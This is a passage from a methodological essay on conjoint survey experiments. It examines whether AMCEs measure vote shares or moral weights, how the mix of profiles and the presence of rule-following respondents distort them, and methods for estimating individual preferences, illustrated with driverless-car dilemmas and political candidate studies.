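The review shows that election researchers mostly analyse votes, but it doesn't show why. A study of individual vote choices counts towards the 87% whether it was meant to explain election results or to find out what voters like. Ganter classified conjoint articles by research question and found that most were about preferences.

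Imai discussed early versions of both sides' papers at a conference in July 2020 and judged the claims of both to be true. In Imai's view, the two sides agree on what the AMCE is and disagree only on whether it is useful for studying elections, which researchers must judge for each application. A party choosing its candidate should look at the AMCE because it needs votes. But nobody can work out from an AMCE, however precise, how many voters are prejudiced against women.

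### The same voters, different candidates

The vote-share interpretation depends on the survey's profiles resembling the election's candidates, but few researchers have tried to match them. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed conjoint articles published in political science journals from 2014 to 2018. In 88% of the articles, researchers gave all levels of each attribute equal probability. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason in the main text for the distribution they used. The paper that introduced the AMCE had recommended equal probabilities unless researchers had a strong reason to choose others.

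De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed a survey by Yoshikuni Ono and Barry Burden, in which 1,583 Americans each judged ten pairs of imaginary candidates for Congress or the presidency. Among congressional candidates, the AMCE of being a woman was −0.09 percentage points (confidence interval −1.71 to 1.48). But the survey assigned party and abortion policy to candidates at random and independently of each other, so two-thirds of the Republican candidates were neutral or pro-choice. Of the 296 Republicans in the 2017–2019 Congress, one was pro-choice and two were neutral.

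The results for Congress were quite different when the distribution of candidate characteristics matched that of real legislators instead of being uniform. Being a woman lowered a candidate's expected vote share by 1.98 points under the Republican distribution and raised it by 5.69 points under the Democratic one. The switch made little difference for presidential candidates, and women had a similar disadvantage in both parties.

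Those figures are less certain than their confidence intervals suggest. Ono and Burden hadn't shown respondents a realistic mix of candidates, so de la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a model to the original answers and simulated new surveys from it, treating the model as true. When they estimated the effects directly from the original answers, for congressional and presidential candidates together, they got −2.87 points with Republican characteristics and +2.84 with Democratic ones, and both intervals included zero. The reanalysis is good evidence that the mix of candidates can matter, but weaker evidence about how much it mattered in this survey.

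A change in the mix alters an attribute's average effect only if that effect varies with the candidate's other attributes or with the opponent. The presidential results barely moved because gender interacted little with anything else in those contests. Party accounted for less than a fifth of the shift in the Democratic congressional estimate, and security policy for about a quarter. The rest came from a combination of other attributes, so researchers can't solve the problem by making only one or two attributes realistic.

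The driverless car population shows how a new mix can reverse the sign of an AMCE. When two groups match in both size and manner of crossing, everybody decides by age, and the average effect of being young is 0.30 × ½ − 0.70 × ½ = −0.20. In all other pairs, 70% of people ignore age, so the effect is 0.30 × ½ = +0.15. If $m$ is the proportion of pairs that match, then

$$\text{AMCE} = -0.20\,m + 0.15\,(1-m).$$

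| How the survey draws each group | Pairs that match | AMCE of being young |
|---|---|---|
| Both sizes and both manners of crossing equally likely | 25% | +0.063 |
| 90% are lone pedestrians, both manners of crossing equally likely | 41% | +0.007 |
| 90% are lone pedestrians, 90% cross with the signal | 67% | −0.085 |

The AMCE reaches zero when about 43% of pairs match. Respondents' preferences are the same throughout the table, yet a researcher could report that people favour the young, are indifferent, or favour the old, depending on how the survey draws the groups.

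Even a perfectly realistic mix of profiles would not show what happens when a real candidate changes. Humphreys (2025) gives an abstract example in *Survey experiments*, restated here in terms of education and competence. Voters care only about competence, and 60% of candidates would be competent only if educated. In a survey, changing a candidate's listed education leaves their listed competence unchanged, so the AMCE of education is zero. Competence has an effect of 0.5, so educating a real candidate would raise their expected vote share by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Bansak and colleagues' result is about changing one listed item while the others stay the same, and Humphreys doesn't accuse them of missing this difference.

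### Ganter's alternative

Ganter objects that the AMCE mixes preferences with the composition of the profiles. Some pairs contain no information about preferences on the attribute. When both groups are young, for example, respondents have to spare one of them, so they spare exactly half of the young groups in such pairs whatever they think about age. Ganter shows that including these pairs shrinks the AMCE towards zero.

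With three or more levels, the composition can also produce an effect between two levels even if respondents split evenly when those two face each other. Suppose respondents split evenly between a child and an adult, but spare the child in 90% of contests with old people and the adult in 60%. The AMCE of being a child rather than an adult comes entirely from contests with old people, and equals 0.30 times the proportion of opponents who are old. That gives 0.10 if a third of opponents are old, 0.15 if half are, and zero if none are.

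As an alternative, Ganter proposes the *average component preference* (ACP), which uses only pairs in which the levels differ. The researcher measures how far choices between any two levels depart from an even split, then averages these departures for each level. With equal weights, the ACP is +0.20 for children, +0.05 for adults and −0.25 for old people. The researcher can also examine the separate comparisons, which show the even split between children and adults that the AMCE does not show.

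Bansak and colleagues correctly reply that the ACP, like the AMCE, averages over respondents and over the other attributes, so it also combines the direction of preferences with their intensity. For the five voters, the ACP of being a woman is 0.55 − 0.50 = +0.05, although three of the five prefer men. Switching to the ACP removes the concern about how often each level appears, but an intense minority can still outweigh the majority.

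### Moral surveys, where nobody votes

As Bansak and colleagues point out, the AMCE measures an average effect on choices in any survey of this kind, whether people choose between politicians or products. The same is true of moral dilemmas, where a researcher can report how many percentage points being young adds to the average proportion of respondents who would spare a group. One could even call that proportion a vote share in an imaginary referendum on each dilemma.

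The case for caring about vote shares doesn't transfer so easily to setting a car's priorities. In an election, an intense minority casts votes that the AMCE counts, and a researcher who ignored them would predict the wrong result. But no one votes on what a car does in a crash. If engineers use AMCEs to set its priorities, they decide to give some people's views on age four times the weight of others' because those people put age first. The equivalence between AMCEs and vote shares doesn't justify that weighting, though there may be a moral argument that does.

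Some uses come close to an election. A manufacturer might want its cars to make decisions that as many people as possible agree with, averaged over the situations the cars encounter. Each person's agreement then works like a vote, and intensity matters for the reason Bansak and colleagues give. But the manufacturer would need to know how people divide on each dilemma, and the AMCE of age doesn't show this because it averages over dilemmas whether or not people agree with sparing the young in them.

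The handedness example is also less persuasive here because ethical debates are often about otherwise identical cases. In politics, preferences between otherwise identical candidates matter little because such candidates almost never run against each other. But someone who asks whether a car should ever take age into account wants to know what people think when the groups differ only in age. A large majority could favour the young in that case while the AMCE stayed near zero, and dismissing their view as unimportant would leave the question unanswered.

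The profile distribution poses a harder problem. De la Cuesta and colleagues could look up the members of Congress, but nobody has a register of the dilemmas that driverless cars will face. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) describes the weighting of profiles as a substantive choice that researchers make, not a quantity they estimate from their data. It also explains that matching a real population may require knowing which attributes occur together, not just the totals for each. A city might know its pedestrians' ages and how many cross against the signal, but not whether the jaywalkers are mostly young. And if rare dilemmas involve the most deaths, weighting dilemmas by frequency may not be right even if the frequencies were known.

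Where no natural distribution exists, de la Cuesta and colleagues recommend trying several of theoretical interest. They did this with a survey on how much voters favour their own party, comparing an electorate that sees each of the other facts about a candidate 20% of the time with one that sees each 80% of the time. A moral survey could recalculate its AMCEs for streets with mostly lone pedestrians, or for crossings where nearly everyone obeys the signal. If an effect keeps its sign under every plausible mix, it would be fairly safe to report without knowing the real mix. The effect of age in the invented population would fail this test.

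Respondents may also assume facts about a dilemma that the survey doesn't state. Humphreys (2026), in *Taking the con out of conjoints and other musings*, gives an example in which an attribute doesn't affect quality but is correlated with two attributes that do. Its apparent effect is +0.25 when the survey lists it alone, −0.25 when the survey also lists one of the others, and zero when the survey lists all three. Similarly, respondents who spare the young may be assuming that old people are in poor health, and the effect of age among the same respondents could differ if the survey also stated each person's health. Humphreys recommends describing an AMCE as the effect of information about an attribute on stated preferences, given the other information in the survey.

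AMCEs also don't measure how much of one moral consideration people would give up for another. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* cautions against reading differences between attribute effects this way. For the 70% of the invented population who put size first, the effect of size is four times as large as the effect of age, but no difference in age, however large, would persuade them to spare the smaller group.

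## People who follow fixed rules can look like people who weigh

People who choose by *weighing* let enough of one attribute make up for a lack of another. People who never weigh anything can produce the same AMCEs, and even the same choice rate for every pair of profiles in the survey. Yet readers often take an AMCE for a moral weight, a measure of how much a feature counts when people add up the reasons on each side. They do so partly because researchers usually show the AMCEs of all attributes on one scale and estimate them with a linear regression, which looks just like a weighted sum. If being larger raises a group's chance of survival by 25 percentage points and being young raises it by 10, readers may conclude that people give number two and a half times the weight of youth, which would be a fair description only of people who weigh.

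### Three rules that average out to weights

Suppose a new population takes the driverless car survey. Half of these people always spare the larger group, 30% always spare the group crossing with the signal, and 20% always spare the younger group. Each person ignores the other two attributes and tosses a coin if the groups tie on the one that matters to them.

If the survey draws every attribute independently and with equal chances, a person who decides by one attribute has an individual effect of 0.50 for that attribute and zero for the others. The AMCEs are therefore

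$$\text{number: } 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25, \qquad \text{crossing: } 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15, \qquad \text{youth: } 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10.$$

In a second population, everyone is identical and everyone weighs. Let each profile have three digits, for number, crossing and youth, with 1 for three people, for crossing with the signal and for being young, and 0 for the alternatives. Let $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ be the first group's digits minus the second group's, so that each difference is 1, 0 or −1. Everyone in this population spares the first group with probability

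$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.25\,d_1 + 0.15\,d_2 + 0.10\,d_3.$$

Suppose respondents must choose between sparing three old people crossing against the signal, (1,0,0), and one young person crossing with it, (0,1,1). The first group has an advantage of 0.25 for its size. The second has advantages of 0.15 for crossing lawfully and 0.10 for youth. The totals are equal, so each respondent spares each group half the time.

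In the first population, someone who decides by number spares the first group with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 d_1$. This equals 1 if the group is larger, 0 if it is smaller and one half if the sizes match. The same formula holds for the other two rules, with $d_2$ or $d_3$ in place of $d_1$. Averaging over the population gives

$$0.5\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 d_1\right) + 0.3\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 d_2\right) + 0.2\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 d_3\right) = \tfrac12 + 0.25\,d_1 + 0.15\,d_2 + 0.10\,d_3.$$

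This is the second population's formula, so the two populations have the same choice rate for every pair. A researcher who looks only at choice rates can't tell them apart, no matter how large the sample is or how many interactions the regression includes.

In the first population, each AMCE is half the share of people who follow the corresponding rule. The ratio of 0.25 to 0.10 means that two and a half times as many people look only at number as look only at age, not that people trade lives against youth at that rate. If the larger groups had thirty people instead of three, the first population would answer exactly as before, while people who weigh number against age might well give number more importance.

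### Asking the same person twice

A researcher can tell the two populations apart by showing each person the choice between (1,0,0) and (0,1,1) twice. In the first population, half the people spare the three old pedestrians both times and the other half spare the young one both times. In the second, each person in effect tosses a coin each time, so they repeat their answer only half the time.

Some pairs work better than others for this test. The table shows the four pairs in which the groups differ on every attribute.

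| Pair | Share sparing the first group | Rule followers who repeat their answer | Weighers who repeat their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) against (0,0,0) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| (1,1,0) against (0,0,1) | 80% | 100% | 68% |
| (1,0,1) against (0,1,0) | 70% | 100% | 58% |
| (1,0,0) against (0,1,1) | 50% | 100% | 50% |

A pair in which one group is better on every attribute can't distinguish rule followers from weighers, because both populations always give the same answer. Pairs that tie on an attribute are also less informative, because some rule followers then choose at random. Averaged over all the pairs the survey could draw, rule followers repeat their answers 75% of the time and weighers about 60%.

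A repeated question is informative only if people answer it afresh. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) set out three conditions: nothing relevant has changed between the two occasions, respondents don't remember the first one, and those who drop out are as likely to change their answers as those who stay. To meet these conditions, they put a few other conjoint tasks between two copies of a question in the same survey. They adapted this method from *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026), which used it to survey 9,472 people, none of whom mentioned seeing a question twice.

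A person's answers to different questions contain some of the information that exact repeats would provide. Suppose respondents see (1,0,0) against (0,1,1) and later (1,0,1) against (0,1,0). In the first population, 50% choose the first group both times, 30% choose the second both times, and the 20% who decide by age switch from the second to the first. Nobody in this population switches from the first to the second, but 15% of the second population do. A researcher who calculates only AMCEs will miss this difference, because the calculation pools the answers without regard to who gave them.

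A person who adds up weights with no randomness will give the same answer twice, so stable answers don't prove that someone follows a fixed rule. Repeating a question shows whether a split in the totals comes from people who disagree with each other or from people who are each undecided.

### Evidence from repeated questions

Economists face the same ambiguity. Si (2026) points out in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that if 60% of choices favour A over B, every person may be choosing A with probability 0.6, or 60% of people may always choose A. Si reanalysed a 2018 experiment in which John Clithero asked 31 people to choose between every pair of 17 snacks. They chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. If the participants were all alike and placed the snacks on a single scale of liking, the last figure would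 have to be at least 84%.

People may find it hard to compare a chocolate bar with a fruit snack, or they may have different tastes. Si shows that a population with fixed rankings would give exactly these figures if, for example, 58% put KitKat first and Fruit Snacks last while 39% put Fruit Snacks first. Differences in taste alone could explain the choices among every set of three, four or five snacks in the experiment.

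Clithero had also asked the same people whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar, repeating each question ten times. Of the 31 people, 26 gave the same answer all ten times on both the Fruit Snacks question and the M&M's question. Nine of them preferred Fruit Snacks to 3 Musketeers and 3 Musketeers to M&M's, and six had the opposite order. Of the 26, 13 always chose M&M's over 3 Musketeers and 13 never did, so their pooled answers to that question would look like coin tosses even though each person gave the same answer every time.

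The participants may have remembered their answers and repeated them to be consistent, and choosing a favourite snack is easier than choosing between lives. People are much less consistent in some other choices. In *Stochastic choice and preferences*, an experiment with lotteries, 90% of participants changed their answer to a repeated question when the repetitions were far apart. Even when the same question came three times in a row, and the experimenters had told participants that it would, 71% changed their answer.

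Conjoint surveys fall somewhere in between. Clayton and colleagues reran eight published conjoint studies and found that respondents who saw the same pair again moments later chose the same profile only about 75% of the time. Across 53 surveys, Jenke and King found that, on average, 23% of respondents changed their answer to a repeated question. They attribute much of this to randomness in people themselves, since better question wording did little to reduce it.

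A repeat rate of 75% shows that some people waver, but it does not show whether everyone wavers occasionally or some people waver often. If everyone had a settled preference but accidentally answered against it 15% of the time, they would repeat their answers about 75% of the time. The rate would be the same if half the people never wavered and the other half chose by coin toss. Asking each person ten times would help distinguish these cases, because about 20% of the first population would give the same answer every time, compared with about 50% of the second.

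The closest evidence on moral choices comes from *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), in which people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Each session had 60 choices, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a pair between 6% and 20% of the time.

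Participants were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features split four against four. The patients differed on all eight features in both cases, so a person who looked at only one feature would have found both cases equally easy. The difference suggests that many participants were weighing features, or were at least influenced by more than one. Participants whose choices seemed to depend on fewer features were also more consistent, as one would expect of rule followers. This finding is weaker evidence, because random answers can lead a statistical model to assign importance to features that a person never considered.

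### A strict priority or a steep weight

Even perfectly consistent answers to every question in a survey can't show that a person's priorities are absolute. One person might follow a lexicographic rule with number first, crossing second and youth third. As shown earlier, the Borda scores for this ranking are $4a + 2b + c$, which is a weighted sum. Another person who gave number a weight of 4, crossing 2 and youth 1, and always spared the group with the higher total, would make the same choice in all 28 pairs of different profiles.

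The two people agree because 4 is more than 2 + 1, so lawful crossing and youth together never outweigh a difference in number. They would also agree with weights of 10, 3 and 1, or any others where each weight exceeds the sum of those below it. Such weights exist for any finite number of attributes and levels, if each attribute's weight is made large enough relative to those below it.

Two people who give the same answers in a survey could still disagree about dilemmas outside it. Suppose one person puts lawful crossing above any number of lives, while another treats it as worth ten lives. If the survey's groups have one to five people, their sizes differ by at most four, so both people always spare the lawful group. If fifty people cross against the signal and one crosses with it, the second person would spare the fifty and the first would still spare the one. A survey with groups of up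 to fifty could distinguish these two people, but not the first person from someone who treats lawful crossing as worth a hundred lives. A researcher can refute an absolute priority by finding a difference in group size at which the person gives it up. If the person never gives it up, the researcher learns only that any such difference is larger than those in the survey.

Transport researchers have this problem when they estimate how much people would pay to save an hour of travel. Hess, Rose and Polak (2010), in *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, explain that a person who always takes the cheapest route reveals only an upper limit on what an hour is worth to them, which is the lowest price in the survey. A person who always takes the fastest route reveals only a lower limit.

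### How many people stick to one attribute

People who follow fixed rules are common in travel surveys. Hess and colleagues analysed the answers of 2,197 Danes who each chose about eight times between two routes that differed only in time and cost. Nearly 16% always chose the cheaper route and nearly 6% the faster one. Leaving out those who always chose the cheaper route raised the estimated average value of an hour by 48%, and leaving out those who always chose the faster one lowered it by 25%.

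*Lexicographic answering in travel choice* (Killi, Nossum and Veisten, 2007) found even higher proportions in three Norwegian surveys of commuters and other travellers. Respondents made several rounds of six or nine choices, usually between trips that differed in three attributes. In any one round, between 21% and 41% always chose the trip that was best on one particular attribute. *Lexicographic Preferences in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Campbell, Hutchinson and Scarpa) also reports that many people in an Irish landscape survey chose only by the attribute or attributes that mattered most to them.

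Many of these respondents may not have been following a rule. In one of the Norwegian surveys, only 36% of those who chose by a single attribute said afterwards that only one attribute had been decisive, and in another only 10% did. Few kept to the same attribute throughout. In the survey of car commuters, about a fifth of respondents chose by travel time in any given round, but only 8% did so in all three.

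People who weigh attributes can look by chance as if they follow a rule. In the second population above, a person who sees two groups of different sizes spares the larger one 75% of the time, on average over the other attributes. Over six random pairs like this, 18% of these people would spare the larger group every time, though none of them follows a rule. In the first population, about 51% would. *Inconsistent and Lexicographic Choices in Stated Preference Analysis*, by Rouwendal and Blaeij, similarly shows that answers that look lexicographic, and inconsistent ones, are compatible with the logit model, a standard model in which people add up weighted attributes and a random error.

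The strongest evidence against widespread rule following comes from *Establishing the relevance of non-compensatory choice algorithms from stated choice surveys* (van de Kaa, 2017), a study of 7,147 travellers in the Netherlands who each made twelve choices between time and money. Van de Kaa compared each person's full sequence of answers with the sequences that different ways of deciding would produce. Weighing explained most of the answers if losses could count for more than equal gains, and lexicographic rules added hardly anything. But most sequences, taken alone, fitted several ways of deciding, so van de Kaa distinguished between them by considering who would be likely to use each one, given their income and free time.

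These studies show that apparent rule followers are common enough to change an average substantially, but they don't establish how many people really follow fixed rules. Such people could well be more common in moral surveys, because some may think it always wrong to choose between lives by age, while few regard a cheap bus fare as a matter of principle. Killi and her co-authors note that earlier researchers had linked true lexicographic preferences to basic needs and the environment. They also describe a study in which safety was mainly a threshold that an option had to meet before people traded time against money.

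### Shortcuts and tired respondents

Respondents may also seem to follow a rule because they are tired or bored. They may care about every attribute but look only at the most important one to finish the survey sooner. Hess and colleagues consider this a real possibility, and think that in complex surveys researchers generally can't tell a true rule from an apparent one by the choices alone.

If tiredness were the main cause, rule following should become more common as a survey goes on. Killi and colleagues found no such increase, even though their surveys took about half an hour. Among the car commuters, the share who chose by travel time fell from 22% in the first round to 17% in the third, though the third round also had smaller differences in time and price. *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* gave respondents as many as 30 conjoint tasks and found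 only a limited decline in the quality of their answers.

So fatigue probably explains little, but people may simplify from the first question because comparing several attributes is hard. Killi and colleagues tested this by asking respondents, before they made any choices, how much the difference between the best and worst level of each attribute mattered to them. Among car commuters, 77% of the single-attribute answers came from people who had called the difference on that attribute "very important", compared with 42% for other respondents. People with higher incomes were also more likely to choose by travel time. They conclude that most of these respondents had steep weights, and that the survey's range of times and prices was too narrow to make them trade one attribute for another. The evidence fits their conclusion, but it also fits people using a shortcut, because someone who considers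 only one attribute will naturally pick the one they care about most.

People's reliance on an attribute can also change with practice. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants in the kidney study came to use fewer features over the sessions. They may have grown careless, or they may have decided on reflection that some features shouldn't count. An engineer would want to ignore a change caused by carelessness and respect one caused by reflection, but both would look the same in the data.

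If shortcuts are common, fewer people hold strict moral priorities than their answers suggest, but the AMCE still isn't a moral weight. If half the respondents look only at number because it is quick to compare, the AMCE of number is still 0.25 and still reflects how many people took that shortcut. It doesn't show how they would weigh number against age after careful thought. A researcher could learn more about that by offering a more extreme choice to the people who never traded. Killi and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that some respondents begin to trade when the compensation is larger. In the driverless car survey, someone who has always spared the lawful group could be given a dilemma with twenty people in the other group.

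## Ways to recover what individuals prefer

To count how many people would rather spare the young, researchers have to estimate the effect of being young for each person, not just the average for the sample. In the driverless car population where 30% put youth first, this effect is +1/2 for those people and −1/8 for the other 70%. If researchers knew each person's effect, they could count the positive ones, but most respondents answer too few questions to estimate it. Researchers can ask each person many more questions, or they can fill the gaps with answers from similar people. The second method needs fewer answers from each person but can bring back the problem with averages.

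### A separate regression for each respondent

In *Estimating and Using Individual Marginal Component Effects from Conjoint Experiments*, Zhirkov asks each person to rate between 20 and 30 profiles and runs a separate regression on each person's ratings. For a two-level attribute, this amounts to the person's average rating of profiles with one level minus their average rating of profiles with the other. Each individual effect has its own standard error. The method requires only the assumptions behind the AMCE, namely independent randomisation and answers that don't depend on the order of the profiles.

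Estimating each respondent's preferences separately requires an unusual survey. Respondents give ratings instead of choices, because a regression on one person's few answers works better with a numerical scale. Each attribute should have as few levels as possible, because the regression can't estimate the effect of a level that the respondent never saw.

In December 2019, Zhirkov had 929 Americans each rate 30 imaginary immigrants from 0 to 10. The table shows how many respondents had an individual effect whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

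| Immigrant's attribute | Reliably in favour | Reliably against | Too uncertain to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some college education | 24.0% | 1.2% | 74.8% |
| Good English | 21.3% | 1.2% | 77.5% |
| No immigration violations | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.7% |
| Young | 3.8% | 3.2% | 93.0% |
| Female | 2.7% | 2.9% | 94.4% |
| White | 4.4% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Zhirkov concludes that only a minority of respondents have clear preferences, and that those preferences are strong enough to produce the average effects. The table doesn't establish this. Suppose every respondent gave one extra point for a college education, and each person's ratings also varied for other reasons, with a standard deviation of two points. If each person rated 15 immigrants with a college education and 15 without, the standard error of that person's estimated effect would be about 0.73 points. Only about a quarter of respondents would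 then have a reliably positive effect, and almost none a reliably negative one, which is close to what Zhirkov found. The people in the last column may be indifferent, or they may have mild preferences that 30 ratings are too few to detect.

Counting only the reliable effects also favours people with intense preferences. In the driverless car population, a researcher would easily detect effects of 1/2 and miss many effects of −1/8, so the minority would again look larger than it is.

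### Predicting effects from people's traits

In *How to detect heterogeneity in conjoint experiments*, Robinson and Duch use ordinary forced choices and analyse everyone's answers together. Their method also requires data on each respondent's traits, such as age, country and political ideology. Comparing subgroups by hand would leave few answers in each. In *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments*, Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2025) warn that conjoint surveys often have too little data to compare subgroups reliably.

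Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts whether a person will choose a profile, given the profile's attributes and the person's traits. Robinson and Duch add up many small decision trees, each of which splits the data by conditions such as "over 37" and tries to explain what the other trees leave unexplained.
2. For every profile a person saw, predict the choice with the attribute at one level and then at the other, and subtract.
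3. Average these differences over all the profiles that the person saw.

The method estimates an effect for each person, with a range of uncertainty. It assumes that the recorded traits capture how people differ, so two people with the same traits who saw the same profiles get the same estimate.

Robinson and Duch applied this to data from an earlier survey, in which 15,536 people in 13 countries each chose eight times which of two people should get a COVID-19 vaccine first. Having a low income raised a person's chance of being chosen by about one percentage point among right-leaning respondents, and by up to about four times as much among others. Respondents over 37 gave 65-year-olds an advantage about 20% larger than younger respondents did.

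Robinson and Duch also ran a separate regression for each person on the same data. With only 16 profiles per person, 34% of the estimates for low income were impossible, because they implied a change in probability of more than 100 percentage points. The rest had a correlation of −0.01 with right-wing ideology, compared with −0.75 for the tree-based estimates. Robinson and Duch acknowledge that these were poor conditions for Zhirkov's method, which calls for ratings and more profiles. The comparison also favors the tree-based estimates because ideology was one of the traits used to make them, so they probably follow ideology more closely than people's actual preferences do.

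### Sorting people into groups

Goplerud, Imai and Pashley (2022), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments*, assume that the population consists of a few groups, each with its own pattern of choices. The researcher supplies the respondents' choices, their traits and the number of groups. The method returns a set of AMCEs for each group and each person's probability of belonging to it. These probabilities depend on people's choices as well as their traits, so two people with the same traits can end up in different groups.

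This could suit the earlier population, in which each person considers only number, only crossing or only age. A researcher who asked for three groups might recover all three rules, because each person's answers form a distinctive pattern.

Goplerud and colleagues reanalysed 5,337 choices between immigrants by 1,069 Americans. When they divided respondents into two groups, one group, containing at least a third of respondents, cared much more about country of origin, favouring Germans most and Iraqis least. People with high scores for prejudice against Hispanics were more likely to belong to this group. The other group cared little about country and more about education and the reason for immigrating. When they divided respondents into three groups, this second group mostly split in two. One part leaned Republican and put more emphasis on past unauthorised entry, while the other leaned Democratic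 and slightly favoured people fleeing persecution.

The two-group and three-group models predicted new choices equally well, so we can't tell from the data how many kinds of respondent there are. Goplerud and colleagues' method recovered three known groups well in simulations, but they haven't proved that data from such a survey can always identify the groups. The method also pulls effects towards zero, which made its stated uncertainty too small. And because the effect within each group is still an AMCE, a minority with strong preferences can outweigh the rest of the group.

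### A neural network inside a choice model

Acharya and colleagues estimate how much weight people give each attribute. From these weights they can calculate the fraction of people who favour an attribute, which Bansak and colleagues had thought essentially impossible to recover from an ordinary conjoint survey.

They feed each respondent's traits, $Z$, into a neural network, a flexible function with many adjustable numbers. The network's output is a list of weights, $\beta(Z)$, with one weight for each attribute level apart from the reference levels. The weights then go into a logit model, which gives the probability that the respondent chooses the first profile:

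$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta x \cdot \beta(Z)}},$$

where $\Delta x$ is the first profile's attributes minus the second's. Suppose people with certain traits get a weight of 1.2 for the larger group, 0.6 for crossing with the signal and 0.4 for youth. If three old people crossing against the signal face one young person crossing with it, the total is 1.2 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and these people spare the three with probability 0.55.

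The researchers adjust the network until its predicted probabilities fit the actual choices as well as possible. To avoid fitting noise, they divide the respondents into ten groups, train the network on nine and use it to estimate weights for the tenth. They repeat this until every respondent has an estimate. A further correction gives valid confidence intervals for the average weights.

The method assumes that people add up weights, with some randomness. Acharya and colleagues suggest checking this by comparing the AMCEs that the model implies with those calculated directly from the data, and in their applications the two are nearly identical. But this check is much weaker than it seems. The best-fitting weights satisfy

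$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta x_k\,(Y - P)\big] = 0$$

for every attribute level $k$, where $Y$ is 1 if the respondent chose the first profile and 0 otherwise. This makes the model's marginal means equal the observed ones, however people actually decide. If the survey randomises attributes independently, the AMCEs then match as well. The population with three fixed rules would pass the test, although nobody in it weighs anything.

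### Candidates, democracy and taxes

Acharya and colleagues tried the method on three published experiments. In the candidate experiment described earlier, where an estimated 83% preferred a woman to an otherwise identical man, the average weight on being female was 0.11 (confidence interval −0.01 to 0.24). Women gave it more weight than men in every party (0.19 against 0.07 among Democrats, and 0.12 against 0.03 among Republicans).

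The 83% figure is much less certain than it looks, because most of these weights are small and a slight shift would change many of their signs. If the weights follow a bell curve, moving their average to the lower end of its confidence interval would reduce the figure to about 46%, and moving it to the upper end would raise it to about 98%. Acharya and colleagues don't give a confidence interval for the 83%, and they describe inference about such fractions as an open problem.

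Respondents split 49 to 51 on empathy. An estimated 56% of Democrats favoured empathetic candidates, compared with 38% of Republicans. The size of the party gap is unclear because the paper reports the average Republican weight as −0.28 in one passage, but as −0.01 for Republican women and −0.08 for Republican men in another.

In an experiment by Graham and Svolik, 1,605 Americans each made about 13 choices between imaginary candidates for a state legislature, some of whom supported undemocratic actions such as ignoring the courts or prosecuting journalists. Graham and Svolik found that only 11.7% of people chose the more democratic candidate regardless of the candidates' other attributes. Acharya and colleagues estimate that over 95% of respondents opposed each of the seven undemocratic actions, and that four of them had no supporters.

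The figures are compatible because democracy counts for 95% of respondents but outranks everything else for 11.7%. On average, respondents gave a weight of +0.66 to a candidate's belonging to their own party and weights from −0.46 to −0.80 to the undemocratic actions. Acharya and colleagues calculate from the individual weights that 40% of liberals, 48% of moderates and 88% of conservatives would accept a candidate who prosecutes journalists in order to get one from their own party.

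In the third experiment, Ballard-Rosa and colleagues asked 2,000 Americans to each make eight choices between tax plans with different rates for six income brackets. Acharya and colleagues estimate that 99.9% of respondents, and 99.7% of Republicans, preferred rates that rise with income. The rate on the highest incomes accounted for 35% of the variation in how much Democrats liked the plans, but only 12% among Republicans, who cared more about the rates on low and middle incomes.

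Respondents in this experiment also stated their ideal tax rates separately, and the network never used those answers, so they provide an outside check on its estimates. Among the 401 people who gave ideal rates for both the top and bottom brackets, the estimated and stated preferences for a gap between the two correlated at 0.43. Similar correlations within each party were about 0.26 to 0.30, so the estimates contain some information about individuals beyond their party. But a correlation shows only that the model ranks people in roughly the right order. If every estimated weight were too high by the same amount, the correlation would not change, but the estimated number of people in favour could be badly wrong.

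### Different people with the same traits

A neural network given only people's recorded traits can't distinguish between people who share them. Suppose no recorded trait predicts who in the driverless car population puts youth first. The network will then estimate the same weight on youth for everyone, with the same sign as the AMCE. Since the AMCE is positive, the researcher will report that 100% of people favour the young, when only 30% do.

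Recording better traits would help but might not be enough. Suppose half the population drives, and 10% of drivers put youth first, compared with 50% of everyone else. The AMCE of youth is then −0.0625 among drivers and +0.1875 among the rest. A researcher who recorded whether people drive would estimate that 50% favour the young, which is closer to the true 30% but still wrong. The estimates that 83% prefer female candidates and that nobody supports some undemocratic actions could both be partly due to this kind of averaging.

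Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are averages for people with the same traits and understate how much individuals differ. They recommend recording many traits, and suggest extending the model to also use the pattern in each person's answers. In their simulations, people's traits completely determined their weights, so the results don't show how serious the problem is. Even then, with 14,818 people making five choices each, the estimated individual weights had an average correlation of only 0.48 with the true ones. The correlation for the estimated shares in favour was much higher, at 0.92.

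Based on further simulations, they advise collecting 3,000 to 5,000 choices in total to estimate population-level quantities, and 8,000 to 10,000 to estimate individual weights accurately. The candidate experiment had 3,573 choices.

Acharya and colleagues say that people who follow fixed rules would require a different model. A rule follower's weights may still have the right sign, but the ratio between two of them would suggest that the person is willing to trade one consideration for another when they aren't.

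### Correcting for inconsistent answers

A person who answers carelessly will seem to have weak preferences about everything, because the logit model measures weights relative to the randomness in the answers. Inconsistency also affects the ordinary AMCE. Clayton and colleagues assume that each respondent has a preference but reports the opposite with probability $\tau$. Someone gives the same answer twice if both answers are right or both are wrong, so the share of repeated answers that agree is

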